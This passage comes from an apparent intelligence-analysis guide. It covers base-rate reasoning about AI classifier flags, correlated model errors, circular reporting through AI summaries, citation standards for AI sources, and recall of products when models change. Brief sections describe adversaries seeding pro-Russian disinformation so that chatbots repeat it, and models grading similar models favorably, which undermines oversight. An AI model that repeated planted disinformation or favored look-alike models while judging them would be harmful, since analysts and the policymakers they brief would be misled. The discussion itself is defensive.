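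Even if the vendor has calibrated the score, so that 94 percent of test sites with that score were plants, the calibration holds only for collections with the same share of plants as the test set. If half of the test sites were plants, only about 3 percent of the sites with that score in the run of 5,000 would be plants.

The rates assumed here would produce 109 flags, but the vendor reported only Output A, so it must have used a stricter threshold than the one in the trials or held back the other flags. If a person chose the site for a good reason, such as a visible containment building, the chance that the flag is correct is higher than 8 percent. If the vendor chose the flag with the highest score, the chance is higher only if trials show that flags with higher scores are more often correct.

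The likelihood ratio gives the same result in a form that is easier to combine with other evidence. It is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate:

0.90 / 0.02 = 45

A flag is 45 times as likely at a real plant as at an innocent site. The analyst writes the base rate, ten real sites to 4,990 innocent ones, as odds of 1 to 499. Multiplying by 45 gives odds of 45 to 499 that a flagged site is real. The probability is 45 / (45 + 499), again about 8 percent.

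When the base rate changes, the chance that a flag is right changes too, but the ratio stays the same as long as the innocent sites are of a similar kind.

| Real plants among 5,000 sites | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 1% |
| 10 | About 8% |
| 50 | About 31% |
| 250 | About 70% |
| 2,500 | About 98% |

Although most of the flags are wrong, a flag raises the chance that a site is a weapons plant from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 12. That may well justify taking new satellite images of all 109 flagged sites, but it isn't enough to tell a cabinet secretary that any particular site is a weapons plant.

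The table also shows why a letter alone is inadequate for a classifier. The Army's manual defined a source's reliability by how often its reports turn out to be true. By that definition, a program with the same error rates would get an A if half the sites are plants and an E if 10 are. In the run with 10 plants, it is also correct for 99.98 percent of the sites it doesn't flag, though mostly because plants are rare. The product should therefore give the two error rates and the assumed base rate, whatever letter the agency uses.

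People who work with tests every day make this mistake too. Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978) gave 60 staff and students from Harvard's medical school and its teaching hospitals a similar problem, about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy people. The chance that someone with a positive result has the disease is about 2 percent. Eleven people got this right, and 27 answered 95 percent.

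The base rate is usually the weakest number in the calculation. Nobody knows how many undeclared biological plants exist, and the vendor may have chosen its 5,000 sites because they looked suspicious, which would make plants more common among them. An analyst should run the calculation with a low, a middle and a high base rate. If the conclusion changes, the product should give the range.

The false-positive rate matters almost as much. If it were 0.1 percent instead of 2 percent, about 9 flags in 14 would be right, and if it were 5 percent, about 9 in 259 would be. A trial of 60 innocent sites with no false alarms is consistent with both rates, so the chance that a flag is right could be anywhere from about 3 percent to 64 percent.

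### When a second model agrees

The obvious next step is to ask another vendor to run its own classifier on the same sites. If that classifier has the same error rates and also flags the site, whether its result helps depends almost entirely on whether the two classifiers make mistakes on the same sites.

If the two classifiers' errors are independent, the second flags 90 percent of the 9 real plants that the first found, or about 8, and 2 percent of the 100 false alarms, or 2. Of the 10 sites that both classifiers flag, 8 are real, so agreement raises the chance that a flagged site is real from 8 percent to about 80 percent. The analyst is multiplying the odds by 45 a second time. Samet's captains put "probably true" at 79 percent on average, so a digit of 2 would now be fair.

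Now suppose that the classifiers learned from similar images and both confuse breweries with weapons plants. The second confirms 95 percent of the first's correct flags but also repeats 80 percent of its false ones. Both classifiers flag about 8.6 real plants and 80 innocent sites, so a site flagged by both has about a 10 percent chance of being a weapons plant. The second flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2, so it adds almost no evidence.

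Testing the two classifiers separately can't distinguish these cases, because the second classifier can have a 90 percent detection rate and a 2 percent false-positive rate in both. The cases differ in which innocent sites it flags, and an analyst learns that only if someone runs both classifiers on the same known sites and compares their mistakes.

Such a comparison needs many sites. With a false-positive rate of 2 percent, 1,000 innocent sites produce only about 20 false alarms from the first classifier. Even if the second classifier repeats none of them, the true share it would repeat could be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If the second classifier still finds 90 percent of the real plants, the chance that a doubly flagged site is real could be as low as 37 percent. The agency could avoid testing new sites by asking both vendors for their scores on sites it already knows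 to be innocent.

An analyst also has to count the models that disagree. If someone tries five classifiers and the product mentions only the two that flagged the site, the reader will think the evidence is stronger than it is. The same happens when someone asks several language models a question and keeps only the answers that match.

### Why models make the same mistakes

Research on language models suggests that shared errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a four-option question, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated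 errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. It also found that models grading other models' answers favored models that resembled themselves. An analyst who asks a second language model to check Output B could therefore get a favorable verdict because the two models are similar rather than because the output is accurate.

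These results complicate the natural way for an agency to get a second opinion, which is to buy the two best models. A weaker model of a different kind might make errors that are more independent. Both studies relied heavily on exam-style questions, in which some wrong answers are designed to be tempting, so the figures for intelligence work could be lower or higher.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020), an older study of image classifiers, compared which pictures classifiers and people got wrong. The classifiers tended to fail on the same pictures, even when their designs differed. Their errors overlapped with people's only slightly more than expected by chance. Newer classifiers may behave more like people, but the finding supports asking an imagery specialist before paying for another classifier.

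Search tools can miss the same material as well as make the same errors. In Al Kalbani and colleagues' 2026 test, all five tools missed the same 45 articles. If five tools find no report of a centrifuge purchase, their results are therefore not five independent confirmations that no such report exists.

Two separate imagery vendors may also adapt the same freely available model, train on the same public collection of satellite pictures, or hire the same firm to label examples. Even if they share none of this, they may have bought the same satellite image of the site. If someone has put up a decoy there, it will appear in the image that both classifiers analyze.

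### When a model's text comes back as confirmation

NATO's doctrine warns about circular reporting, which happens when several offices pass on one source's report and a reader mistakes the copies for separate reports. The 2002 estimate made a related mistake when it attributed the mobile plants to multiple sources. Language models make circular reporting more likely because they reword what they repeat, so two AI summaries of the same cable may not have a sentence in common.

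Output B could come back to the analyst who asked for it. The analyst copies the statement about fermentation equipment into an internal note and marks it as unconfirmed. A colleague uses the note in a background paper but leaves out the mark, and the paper goes into the report collection. A month later, another analyst asks the model about the institute, and it answers with a citation to the paper. The citation is genuine and the paper supports the claim, so the answer passes the checks that catch invented references, even though no one has seen an invoice for the equipment.

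Something similar has happened in science. In an article for The Conversation, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy." It appears to have begun when software scanned a paper from the 1950s and joined words from two neighboring columns. A translation error from Persian may have produced it again decades later. By 2025 it had appeared in 22 papers, and the researchers found that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic supplied it when given a suitable passage to complete. Anyone who checked the term with both companies' models and then searched the literature would have found that all three sources agreed.

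Adversaries can try to cause this deliberately. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false stories from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites, and found that they repeated the stories 33 percent of the time. *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots repeated disinformation in only 5 percent of answers and referred to Pravda sites in 8 percent. It concluded that the chatbots used these sites mainly when better sources on a subject were scarce. This is still a risk for analysts researching obscure institutes, because better sources on them are scarce.

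An analyst can check for a loop by arranging the supporting items by date and finding the earliest. If everything that mentions the purchase is later than Output B, the items may all come from it. Recurring odd details, such as a misspelled company name, also suggest a common origin. ICD 505's requirement to tell recipients when AI has produced their data helps here, because a label that stays attached to the statement would let the second analyst recognize it as AI output. Agencies could also keep AI-written notes out of the collections their models search, or at least let analysts exclude them.

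### Listing what each source depends on

Independent corroboration is support from a source whose errors do not share a cause with those of the first. An analyst can look for shared causes before counting anything as corroboration:

1. For each item, write down who or what first observed the fact, and when. If an item only repeats another, replace it with the original.
2. For each model, list the input, the training data and labels, the model it was built from, the collection it searched and the wording of the prompt. For each person, list their own informants and whether they had seen the model's result.
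3. Mark everything that occurs under more than one item.
4. For each shared entry, suppose that it is wrong and see which items would still support the judgment. Treat those that would fail together as one source.
5. If two models are still separate, look for a trial of both on the same cases. If there is none, use the figure for one model.

Suppose the site in Output A belongs to the institute in Output B. The analyst has six items that all seem to point to a weapons program.

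| Item | What it depends on | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Output A | One satellite image and the vendor's labels | Raises the chance to about 8% |
| Second vendor's classifier | The same image and the same public training pictures | Very little without a joint trial |
| Imagery specialist | The same image, examined before seeing the label | Confirms the stacks and the fence, but not the building's function |
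| Output B | A report collection that includes a note about Output A | Nothing until the analyst finds an earlier report |
| News article | An unnamed "satellite analysis" that came from the first vendor | Nothing |
| Customs record | A foreign customs service's files | Separate evidence that the institute bought a fermenter |

The six items amount to two lines of evidence, the image and the customs record. The analyst can combine them using another likelihood ratio. If such purchases are five times as common among real plants as among innocent sites that the classifier flags, the odds rise from 45:499 to 225:499, a probability of about 31 percent. The analyst has to compare against flagged innocent sites because many of those are breweries, which buy fermenters. If the purchase is as common among flagged innocent sites as among real plants, the customs record leaves the probability at 8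 percent, even though it is accurate and independent.

The factor of five is a judgment, and an analyst will rarely have good data for it, but writing it down lets a colleague challenge it. It also helps to look for evidence that would be hard to explain if the site were a brewery, such as a shipment of protective suits or a military guard, instead of more opinions about the same picture.

Often the analyst won't be able to complete the list. If a vendor withholds its training images, the analyst can't check whether a competitor used the same ones, and a foreign service may not say where its report came from. When the analyst can't tell whether two sources are independent, it is safer to assume they aren't. This will sometimes undervalue a real confirmation, but the usual result is a delay while someone collects better evidence. Treating a copy as a confirmation can give a policymaker a judgment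 stated with far more confidence than the evidence supports.

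## Writing the source descriptor and the summary statement

After testing and grading, an analyst may have many results and only two or three sentences to explain what they mean. ICD 206 offers little guidance on the wording, but one ODNI standard deals with AI directly. ICS 206-01, signed on December 2, 2024, covers the citation of public and commercial information and includes instructions for machine learning, computer vision (software that interprets images) and generative AI.

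### What ICS 206-01 asks for

The standard replaced a 2017 version that was not public. According to Pangea Research, which publishes guides to open-source tradecraft, the older version did not mention AI. The new one treats an AI tool as a source, which largely settles whether to call such a tool a "source" or a "method" for the material the standard covers.

The citation should give the reader enough information to judge what the tool contributed. Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, a checklist for open-source analysts, lists the tool's name, performance figures such as precision and recall, the origin of the training data, and the model version with its relevant parameters. Pangea Research explains that the details differ by type of system because a computer vision result depends on the training images, accuracy rate and confidence threshold, while a generative model's answer depends on the version,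 the wording of the prompt and any standing instructions. Both sources are commentators' accounts, so an analyst should take the exact fields from ODNI's text.

Precision, the share of a model's flags that are right, can mislead because it changes with the base rate. Recall is another name for the detection rate. The classifier behind Output A could have a precision of 98 percent in a test where half the sites are plants and 8 percent in the vendor's run. A vendor could truthfully report the 98 percent, and an analyst who copied it into the field would still mislead the reader. The false-positive rate is safer. If the analyst does give precision, the citation should also give the share of test sites that were plants.

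The standard also has a rule for third-party data. Pangea Research explains that when a provider is not the original source, the citation should identify who owns or created the data, where it is stored, and what anyone has changed or added. For Output A, the satellite operator took the picture and the vendor added a label and a score, so the citation should name both companies and attribute the label to the vendor.

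ODNI's own example for generative AI is weaker. Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* reproduces two sample descriptors from the standard. The first describes a website hosted by a think tank and warns that its authors do factual research but often write from the think tank's policy position. The second names an AI platform and gives the prompt, which requests a formal report on Beijing with citations from National Geographic. The prompt is useful because it lets a reader see whether the question was leading. But the sample doesn't help a reader decide whether the answer is right, even though the standard defines a descriptor as an account of what affects a source's quality or credibility.

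### Which models it reaches

ICS 206-01 applies to all-source products as well as open-source ones, according to MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data AI Services Guidelines*, so an analyst who cites a commercial classifier in an assessment built mainly on secret reports has to follow it. However, the standard's title and definitions limit it to public information, commercial information and intelligence derived from them.

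Output A is within those limits. The definition of commercially available information includes data that companies provide exclusively to the government, so a private contract does not exempt the vendor's result. Output B seems to be outside the limits, because it comes from an agency's model searching intelligence reports. The same is true of the output of an agency's own classifier run on government satellite images, and probably of a result that a foreign service shares from its own secret collection.

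For these outputs the analyst has only the general rules in ICD 203 and ICD 206, and any duties still in force under ICD 505 to label AI output and keep it traceable. None of these directives lists fields to record for a model. The standard's boundary is also hard to apply. If an agency's collection holds both news articles and diplomatic cables, the standard would cover an answer based on the articles but not one based on the cables, and without a retrieval log the analyst may not know which the model used. It would be simpler to record the same fields for every model, whatever data it ran on.

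More guidance may come. The intelligence community's open-source executive, Jason Barrett, called the standard "the first of several updates" in GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*.

A vendor may refuse to supply the information for some fields. Leaving a field blank would suggest that the analyst forgot it, so the analyst should record there that the vendor declined, and when.

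### A descriptor for Output A

Suppose the agency has tested the vendor's classifier on 10 former weapons plants and 1,000 innocent industrial sites. A poor descriptor of Output A might read:

> A validated, high-accuracy commercial AI model identified the site as a biological production plant with 94 percent confidence.

A good one is longer:

> A commercial vendor's image classifier (version 3.2, run on March 4) flagged the site as a possible undeclared biological production plant. In an agency trial, the same version flagged 9 of 10 former weapons plants and 20 of 1,000 legitimate industrial sites. Because such plants are rare, probably only about 1 flag in 12 is correct. The vendor refuses to disclose its training images or to say whether it discarded other flags. An agency imagery specialist, who saw the image before the label, confirmed ventilation stacks and a double fence but could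 not determine the building's function. No independent source has confirmed it.

"Flagged" replaces "identified", which implies that the answer is right. The poor version dropped the word "possible", which was in the vendor's label.

This version omits the 94 percent score because a reader would take it as a probability or as the analysts' own confidence, and it is neither. The score belongs in the saved record. If the endnote mentions the score, it should include an explanation that the score measures how closely an image matches a learned pattern.

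Two counts replace "high-accuracy". They show both kinds of error and, unlike percentages, how small the trial was. Detecting nine plants out of ten is an observed rate of 90 percent, but at 95 percent confidence the true rate could be as low as 61 percent. Naming the agency, the version and the test cases gives the reader the information that "validated" was meant to convey.

The sentence about 1 flag in 12 matters most. A reader who sees only the two counts will probably conclude that the flag is almost certainly right, as many of the Harvard doctors and students did with a similar problem. The estimate assumes that about 10 of the vendor's 5,000 sites are real plants. The endnote should state that assumption and give the range, from about 1 percent of flags being right if there were one real plant to about 31 percent if there were 50.

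The good version also gives the reason for each gap. "Training data unknown" could mean that nobody asked, that nobody kept a record, or that the vendor refused. A reader with influence over contracts can act on a refusal. The discarded flags matter because, at the trial's error rates, a run of this size would produce about 109 flags, and the vendor reported one.

The last two sentences separate what a person saw from what a program inferred. They also make clear that the specialist's check was genuine, because the label could not have influenced it, but did not settle the main question.

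The descriptor attributes the trial results and the specialist's opinion to the agency because the vendor supplied neither. This attribution helps meet ODNI's requirement to mark and explain what analysts add to a source's own description.

This version has about 100 words, too many for the main text of a one-page assessment. ICD 206 lets the endnote carry the descriptor, so the text could use a short form:

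> A commercial image classifier, most of whose flags are probably wrong, marked the site as a possible undeclared biological plant.

If there is room for only one fact about the classifier, it should be this one. "A commercial AI model" would be even shorter but would leave the reader guessing.

### A descriptor for Output B

The poor version of Output B's descriptor is tempting because it sounds like ordinary intelligence prose:

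> According to AI analysis of credible intelligence reporting, the institute has bought fermentation equipment.

Suppose that the system kept no log and that a search of the collection found nothing. The agency has also asked the model about 40 purchases that its reports describe and 40 that they do not mention. A good version would be:

> On May 12 an agency language model produced a statement that the institute had bought fermentation equipment, but it cited no report. The system kept no record of the reports it used. Two analysts searched the same collection and found no report of the purchase. In agency tests, the model's output affirmed 36 of 40 purchases described in reports and 24 of 40 that appeared in no report. Nobody outside the office that runs the model has checked those tests.

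The phrase "credible intelligence reporting" gives the model's sentence the credibility of a collection that may not contain it. The good version states that two people looked and found nothing. It also identifies the kind of opacity, which here results from the agency not keeping a log. Negotiating with a vendor won't recover the basis of this answer, but the agency can start keeping logs for the next one.

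The test covers the same task as the output, stating whether a purchase took place. A score for summarizing reports or answering exam questions would have looked better but been less informative. Dividing 36 in 40 by 24 in 40 gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so the model's statement is very weak evidence that any report describes the purchase, and the failed search counts against it.

A descriptor like this is a reason to leave the sentence out. The analyst could instead pass the statement to collectors as a lead, or tell the reader that the agency has no report of a purchase. Writing the descriptor before the analytic paragraph would help, because it is harder to drop a claim once a paragraph depends on it. If the search finds a good report, the analyst should cite that report and use its descriptor.

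### Adjectives that need an object

All three words to avoid in these descriptors can be true. They mislead because the reader has to supply what they refer to.

| Word | What the reader has to guess | Wording that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Credible | Whether the source has a good record or the claim is only plausible | "The purchase is plausible, but nobody has tested the model on Korean reports" |
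| High-accuracy | The task, the test cases and the kind of error | "Wrongly flagged 20 of 1,000 innocent industrial sites" |
| Validated | Who checked what, and for which use | "The agency tested version 3.2 on 1,010 sites; it has not tested it on desert sites" |

In 2002, "credible" meant that the trucks Curveball described were feasible, but readers could easily take it to mean that he was trustworthy. "High-accuracy" can mislead readers in a similar way, because Output A's classifier is right about 98 percent of the 5,000 sites, but about 11 in 12 of its flags are wrong.

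"Validated" often refers to a process, as NGA's accreditation does. An analyst could truthfully write that an accredited model flagged the site, but many readers would think NGA had endorsed the flag. "NGA has accredited the developer's test procedures" would be clearer.

### Saying what would remain without the model

A descriptor covers one source, while the source summary statement covers all the sources in the product. When the product uses an opaque output, the most useful sentence in the statement is the one on how much weaker the judgment would be if that output were wrong.

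For the site in Output A, the analyst has two independent lines of evidence: the flagged image and a customs record showing that the institute bought a fermenter. Suppose that all ten real plants among the 5,000 sites have bought fermenters, and so have 100 of the 4,990 innocent sites, including 20 of the 100 that the classifier flags. Then 9 plants and 20 innocent sites have both a flag and a purchase, so the chance that this site is a plant is 9 in 29, or about 31 percent. The chance would be about 9 percent (10 in 110) based on the purchase alone and about 8 percent based on the flag alone.

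The statement might then read:

> This judgment rests about equally on a satellite image that a commercial classifier flagged and a customs record of a fermenter purchase. With both, the site is unlikely to be an undeclared biological plant (about 31 percent). It would be very unlikely without the flag (about 9 percent) or without the customs record (about 8 percent). These figures depend on rough estimates of how many such plants exist and how often legitimate sites buy fermenters. A second classifier and a news article agree with the flag but are not independent of it. No source reports biological agents at the site.

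The statement identifies the two sources that matter to the judgment, as ODNI asks, and explains why two apparent confirmations do not count. It leaves out Output B, which contributes nothing to the judgment.

Without the classifier, the specialist could still see the stacks and the fence in the image. If those features are more common at weapons plants than elsewhere, the chance without the flag would be somewhat above 9 percent. The flag would then add less than it seems to, because the classifier may be responding to the same features. The analyst should also tell the reader if the classifier was the only reason anyone looked at this site, since evidence gathered afterward can be selective.

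Often no calculation is possible, but a plain sentence is enough. For Output B, it could be "Without the model's answer, there is no evidence of a purchase." If the 2002 estimate had included a sentence on how little evidence would remain without Curveball, its readers would have known how much depended on one source.

ODNI only encourages summary statements, but an agency could reasonably require one whenever removing a model's output would change which term on ICD 203's scale applies to a judgment.

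### How much detail senior readers want

A minister with ten minutes will not read six sentences about an image classifier, but someone has to see those details in order to challenge them. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for ministers, and GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, commissioned the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute to study this problem.

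In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) reviewed earlier research and held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They then ran a tabletop exercise on election security for 16 senior officials from across the British government, who received assessments based on invented results from a realistic classifier.

The officials questioned the AI results much more closely than they usually question intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with results that nobody could interpret, and they wanted corroboration from sources they could understand. They trusted AI more to detect an event than to explain its cause. They would let it prompt an investigation, but would not take high-stakes action on AI results alone.

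The officials differed over technical detail. A minority asked about the system's past use, evaluation and training. Those with technical knowledge led the conversation, which shut the others out of parts of it. One participant, who admitted to knowing very little about AI, "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

The people interviewed generally thought that most finished products need only say that AI was used, because weighing the error rates is the analyst's job. They also worried that describing a tool in detail might lead decision makers to give it more weight and neglect other sources. That is a serious argument for brevity, but an analyst who discloses only that AI was involved asks readers to trust a calculation they cannot see. Curveball's case shows what can happen when analysts pass on a conclusion without explaining the weaknesses of its source.

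Hughes and colleagues recommend presenting information about AI in layers. The assessment itself should be clear to people without technical knowledge, with an annex on the system's performance for those who ask. Officials should be able to get a short briefing from an expert before a high-stakes decision that depends on AI. The study's other recommendations include a standard vocabulary for AI's limitations, guidance on when to mention AI at all, training for analysts and officials, and formal accreditation of systems.

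Layers are a good answer to the length problem, and ICD 206 already allows for them by dividing the main text from the endnotes. Hughes and colleagues would have analysts reduce a model's technical measures to accuracy and historic consistency, then combine these into one rating of "statistical confidence" that feeds into the usual terms for uncertainty. For rare targets, this rating would leave out the most important fact, which is how often a result like the one being reported is right. Output A's classifier is right about 98 percent of the sites and normally gives the same image the same score, so it would do well on both measures even though it is wrong about most of the sites it flags. A better top layer would include how often such flags are right.

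The exercise was small, and the study acknowledges that the officials may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. It is good evidence of what officials ask for, but not of which description leads to better decisions, because it did not compare groups that received different descriptions of the same result. Hughes and colleagues expected demands for assurance to fall as AI became familiar, and officials who have used it daily since January 2024 might now react differently.

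The study proposed that the new vocabulary come from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the office that sets Britain's analytic standards. PHIA (2025) has since published its *Common Analytical Standards*, which call for fully referenced products and let each organization add its own requirements. These standards are high-level principles, and it is not publicly clear whether PHIA has also written the AI guidance.

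PHIA generally prefers to express uncertainty in words rather than numbers. According to its *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment*, a figure such as 55 percent would make judgments look too precise, since most of them do not rest on quantitative data. This is a fair reason to write "unlikely" in a judgment about a weapons site, but it doesn't apply to a count of false alarms, which is quantitative data. Analysts can therefore give the judgment in words and the test results in numbers.

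American agencies have a similar gap in their guidance. *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026) describes limited doctrine for handling confidence scores and uncertainty. Pierson, who used to direct analysis at NGA, argues that without rules on how a model's errors carry into finished products, organizations fall back on checking images by hand. Her main aim is to get computer vision into use faster, and she thinks the United States already has plenty of oversight. Analysts who want more caution and officials who want faster adoption therefore both have a reason to want clearer descriptions.

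### Labels on automated products

NGA already prints a "machine-generated GEOINT" label on some products that no person has worked on. Vice Adm. Whitworth described the label in Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* (June 2025). It includes a matrix showing whether a machine analyzed the image or distributed the product, and software writes the text of each label from information included with the product. Whitworth suggested that NGA was the first of the 18 agencies to label products this way routinely. He wanted commanders and the president to be able to assess the product and ask further questions.

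A label that distinguishes between kinds of machine involvement is better than a single "AI" stamp, because automatically distributing a human analyst's work is much less risky than automating the analysis. But nothing in Whitworth's account indicates that the label includes error rates, and outsiders cannot check because NGA did not release the template or its full wording. A reader who sees that a machine analyzed the image still needs to know how often that machine is wrong about this kind of object.

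NGA could add this without much work for analysts. If the agency stored each model's test results under its version number, the software that writes the label could insert the relevant line, such as "wrongly flagged 20 of 1,000 innocent industrial sites." If there was no test, the software could insert "not tested for this use."

The label may change. In May 2026, NGA's new director, Bredenkamp, announced a framework for making the agency an "AI first organization," according to Breaking Defense's *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT* (2026). The framework is meant to cover AI governance, but she did not mention labels in her public description of it.

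### Whether readers use the descriptions

A careful descriptor is useful only if it changes what a reader believes. Experiments on this have tested two groups of people, and most of the work on AI labels has tested the public.

In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labeling headlines as AI-generated made people rate them as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. People assumed that AI had done all the work, and the effect disappeared when the researchers explained that AI had only helped. This supports NGA's decision to specify what the machine did.

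Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. About 1,600 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy. Some were told that AI had written the text, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how much the arguments changed people's views. A bare label can therefore cast doubt on accurate information in one setting and have no significant effect on persuasion in another. The label did not identify which items were wrong in either experiment, whereas an error rate begins to do that.

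Descriptions of a source's quality also affect how people use it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an algorithm. Participants used the advice differently depending on whether the adviser was described as highly competent. "High-accuracy" in a descriptor could similarly affect a reader who can't check the claim.

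Giving uncertainty as a number seems to reduce readers' trust only slightly. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*, gave people statistics with and without a margin of error, including in an experiment on the BBC News website. Vague verbal warnings reduced trust more than numerical ranges did. This is some evidence that readers won't dismiss a whole product because its source descriptor admits uncertainty, although they may respond differently to judgements about weapons plants than to unemployment figures.

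Most tests on officials and analysts concern probability, not AI. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) gave national security professionals descriptions of risky operations. Those given numerical probabilities were less willing to approve the operations and more willing to gather further information than those given verbal ones. A reader should respond in roughly the same way to a flag that is right 1 time in 12.

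*Communicating Uncertainty in National Security Intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2023) tested 41 intelligence analysts and larger groups of nonexperts. Most analysts and most nonexperts found numbers more informative than words, though the analysts were about equally divided on which they preferred. Both groups also confused probability with confidence, which is a good reason to keep a classifier's "confidence score" out of the main text. Samet's captains and the analysts whom Kelly and colleagues studied used source grades when they had to judge a report, but they interpreted the same grade differently.

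Together with the British exercise, these results suggest that readers respond to descriptions they are shown and that the wording matters. However, the participants had little else to look at. An official with a pile of papers may never turn to the endnotes, and none of these experiments measured how often that happens. The most important limitation should therefore appear in the sentence that uses the model's output.

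Some readers can't consult the endnotes, because agencies remove sourcing information from products they release to the public. A public assessment of the site in Output A would omit the trial results, the vendor's refusal and the summary statement. The judgment therefore has to be accurate on its own. "The site is unlikely to be a biological weapons plant" would still be a fair account of the evidence without the sourcing, but "AI has identified a suspected biological weapons plant" would not.

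## Correcting products when a model changes or proves wrong

A source description can be accurate when an agency publishes it and wrong six months later. The agency then has to find every product that used the source and tell the recipients. Before the Iraq war, American agencies failed to do this for an Iraqi National Congress (INC) informant who had described mobile biological laboratories.

Defense HUMINT, which handled him, concluded in May 2002 that he was a fabricator and sent out a notice, but did not recall his reporting. Within months analysts were using it again, including in the October 2002 estimate. In February 2003 Powell told the UN Security Council that a defector, an Iraqi major, had confirmed the mobile laboratories.

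In its *Case Study*, the WMD Commission traced this partly to how the service filed its warning. Nobody had electronically attached the notice to the original report, so an analyst who found the report in a database would not see the warning. To catch the problem, the analyst had to remember the notice and recognize that the report came from the same man, which was not always obvious from the text. Even people who knew about the notice missed the connection. A Defense HUMINT division chief who had cleared the INC report for declassification attended both meetings at which officials checked Powell's speech. He later said he had not realized whose information it was.

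The commission also found that no system recorded which finished products relied on which source. The agencies could recall all 101 of Curveball's reports in 2004 because they knew which ones were his, but they had no list of the papers and briefings that analysts had based on those reports.

### What the recall rules now require

ODNI issued its first common recall policy in August 2005. The 2020 replacement, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Standards and Procedures for Revised or Recalled Intelligence Products*, abolishes the term "fabrication notice" and allows only five kinds of notice. Two of them deal with legal, technical or policy problems. The other three are the ones an agency would need after a model error:

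- An administrative revision corrects something that does not affect the substance, such as a misspelling.
- A substantive revision changes the content but does not invalidate the product.
- A substantive recall withdraws the product because of serious doubts about its accuracy, its source or its judgments.

Everyone who received the original must get the notice, which gives the reason, the action expected and a person to contact. Agencies must also be able to find their own products that repeat or depend on a recalled one, and must promptly tell the recipients of those products. These rules would probably have stopped the INC report. But they require an electronic link between the notice and the original only "whenever possible," and the lack of such a link was a large part of the problem in 2002.

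The policy has another gap. An agency must search its products when someone revises or recalls an intelligence product, but a vendor that discovers a fault in its classifier has done neither, and Output A may never have been an intelligence product. An agency could close the gap by issuing each model output as a numbered report before citing it, so that it can recall the output like any other report.

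### One name, several versions

To correct a classifier's errors, the agency has to know which outputs came from the defective version. This is hard to determine if the vendor has changed the model without changing its name.

Such changes seem to be common. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) made hourly checks for more than four months on 189 endpoints, the connections through which customers reach hosted language models. They sent each model the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the first piece of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers looked for shifts in the averages too large to be chance. They found 37 likely changes on 29 endpoints. The method can't distinguish a retrained model from new hardware, and it doesn't show whether the answers got worse.

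Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the company's own investigation of three changes it made to its programming tool and related products in March and April 2026, while the names of the underlying models stayed the same. It lowered the default amount of reasoning. It introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for an hour. It also added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm from that instruction, but broader tests later showed a 3 percent drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days.

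A 3 percent drop is small, but it matters for record-keeping because it did not affect customers who used the same models through Anthropic's programming interface. Two analysts could both have cited "Opus 4.6" on the same day after using systems that behaved differently.

Other changes have been larger. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues held long conversations with ChatGPT-5 and repeated the test two months later. The model still had the same name, but the balance between harmful and helpful behavior had flipped.

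Choosing a model name with a fixed date doesn't guarantee that the configuration behind it stays the same. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, examined 69,600 observations of six model names over two months, using a code that OpenAI attaches to answers to identify the system configuration. None of the names, including the dated ones, referred to a stable enough configuration. An analyst should therefore save any such code along with the version name, and treat the name as the vendor's statement about what it ran.

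### Connecting outputs to products

The record of an output, including the model version, settings and input, is useful for corrections only if someone can search it. Each output needs its own number, which the analyst puts in the endnote. The agency can then list every product that used version 3.2 of the classifier between two dates. The record should also include the software through which the analyst used the model, since that software is what changed in Anthropic's case.

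Much of what corrections require already exists. ODNI has a machine-readable format for source citations, meant partly to help trace collected information to the judgments based on it. ODNI's *Revision Recall* specifies a matching format for revision and recall notices, with fields for the title, type, date, reason and required action. An AI output's number could go where an intelligence report's number goes now.

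The analyst should also record whether the output was the basis for a main judgment, supported a lesser point or only led to a document. This takes a few seconds at the time of writing, and without that record a colleague two years later would have to work it out from the text.

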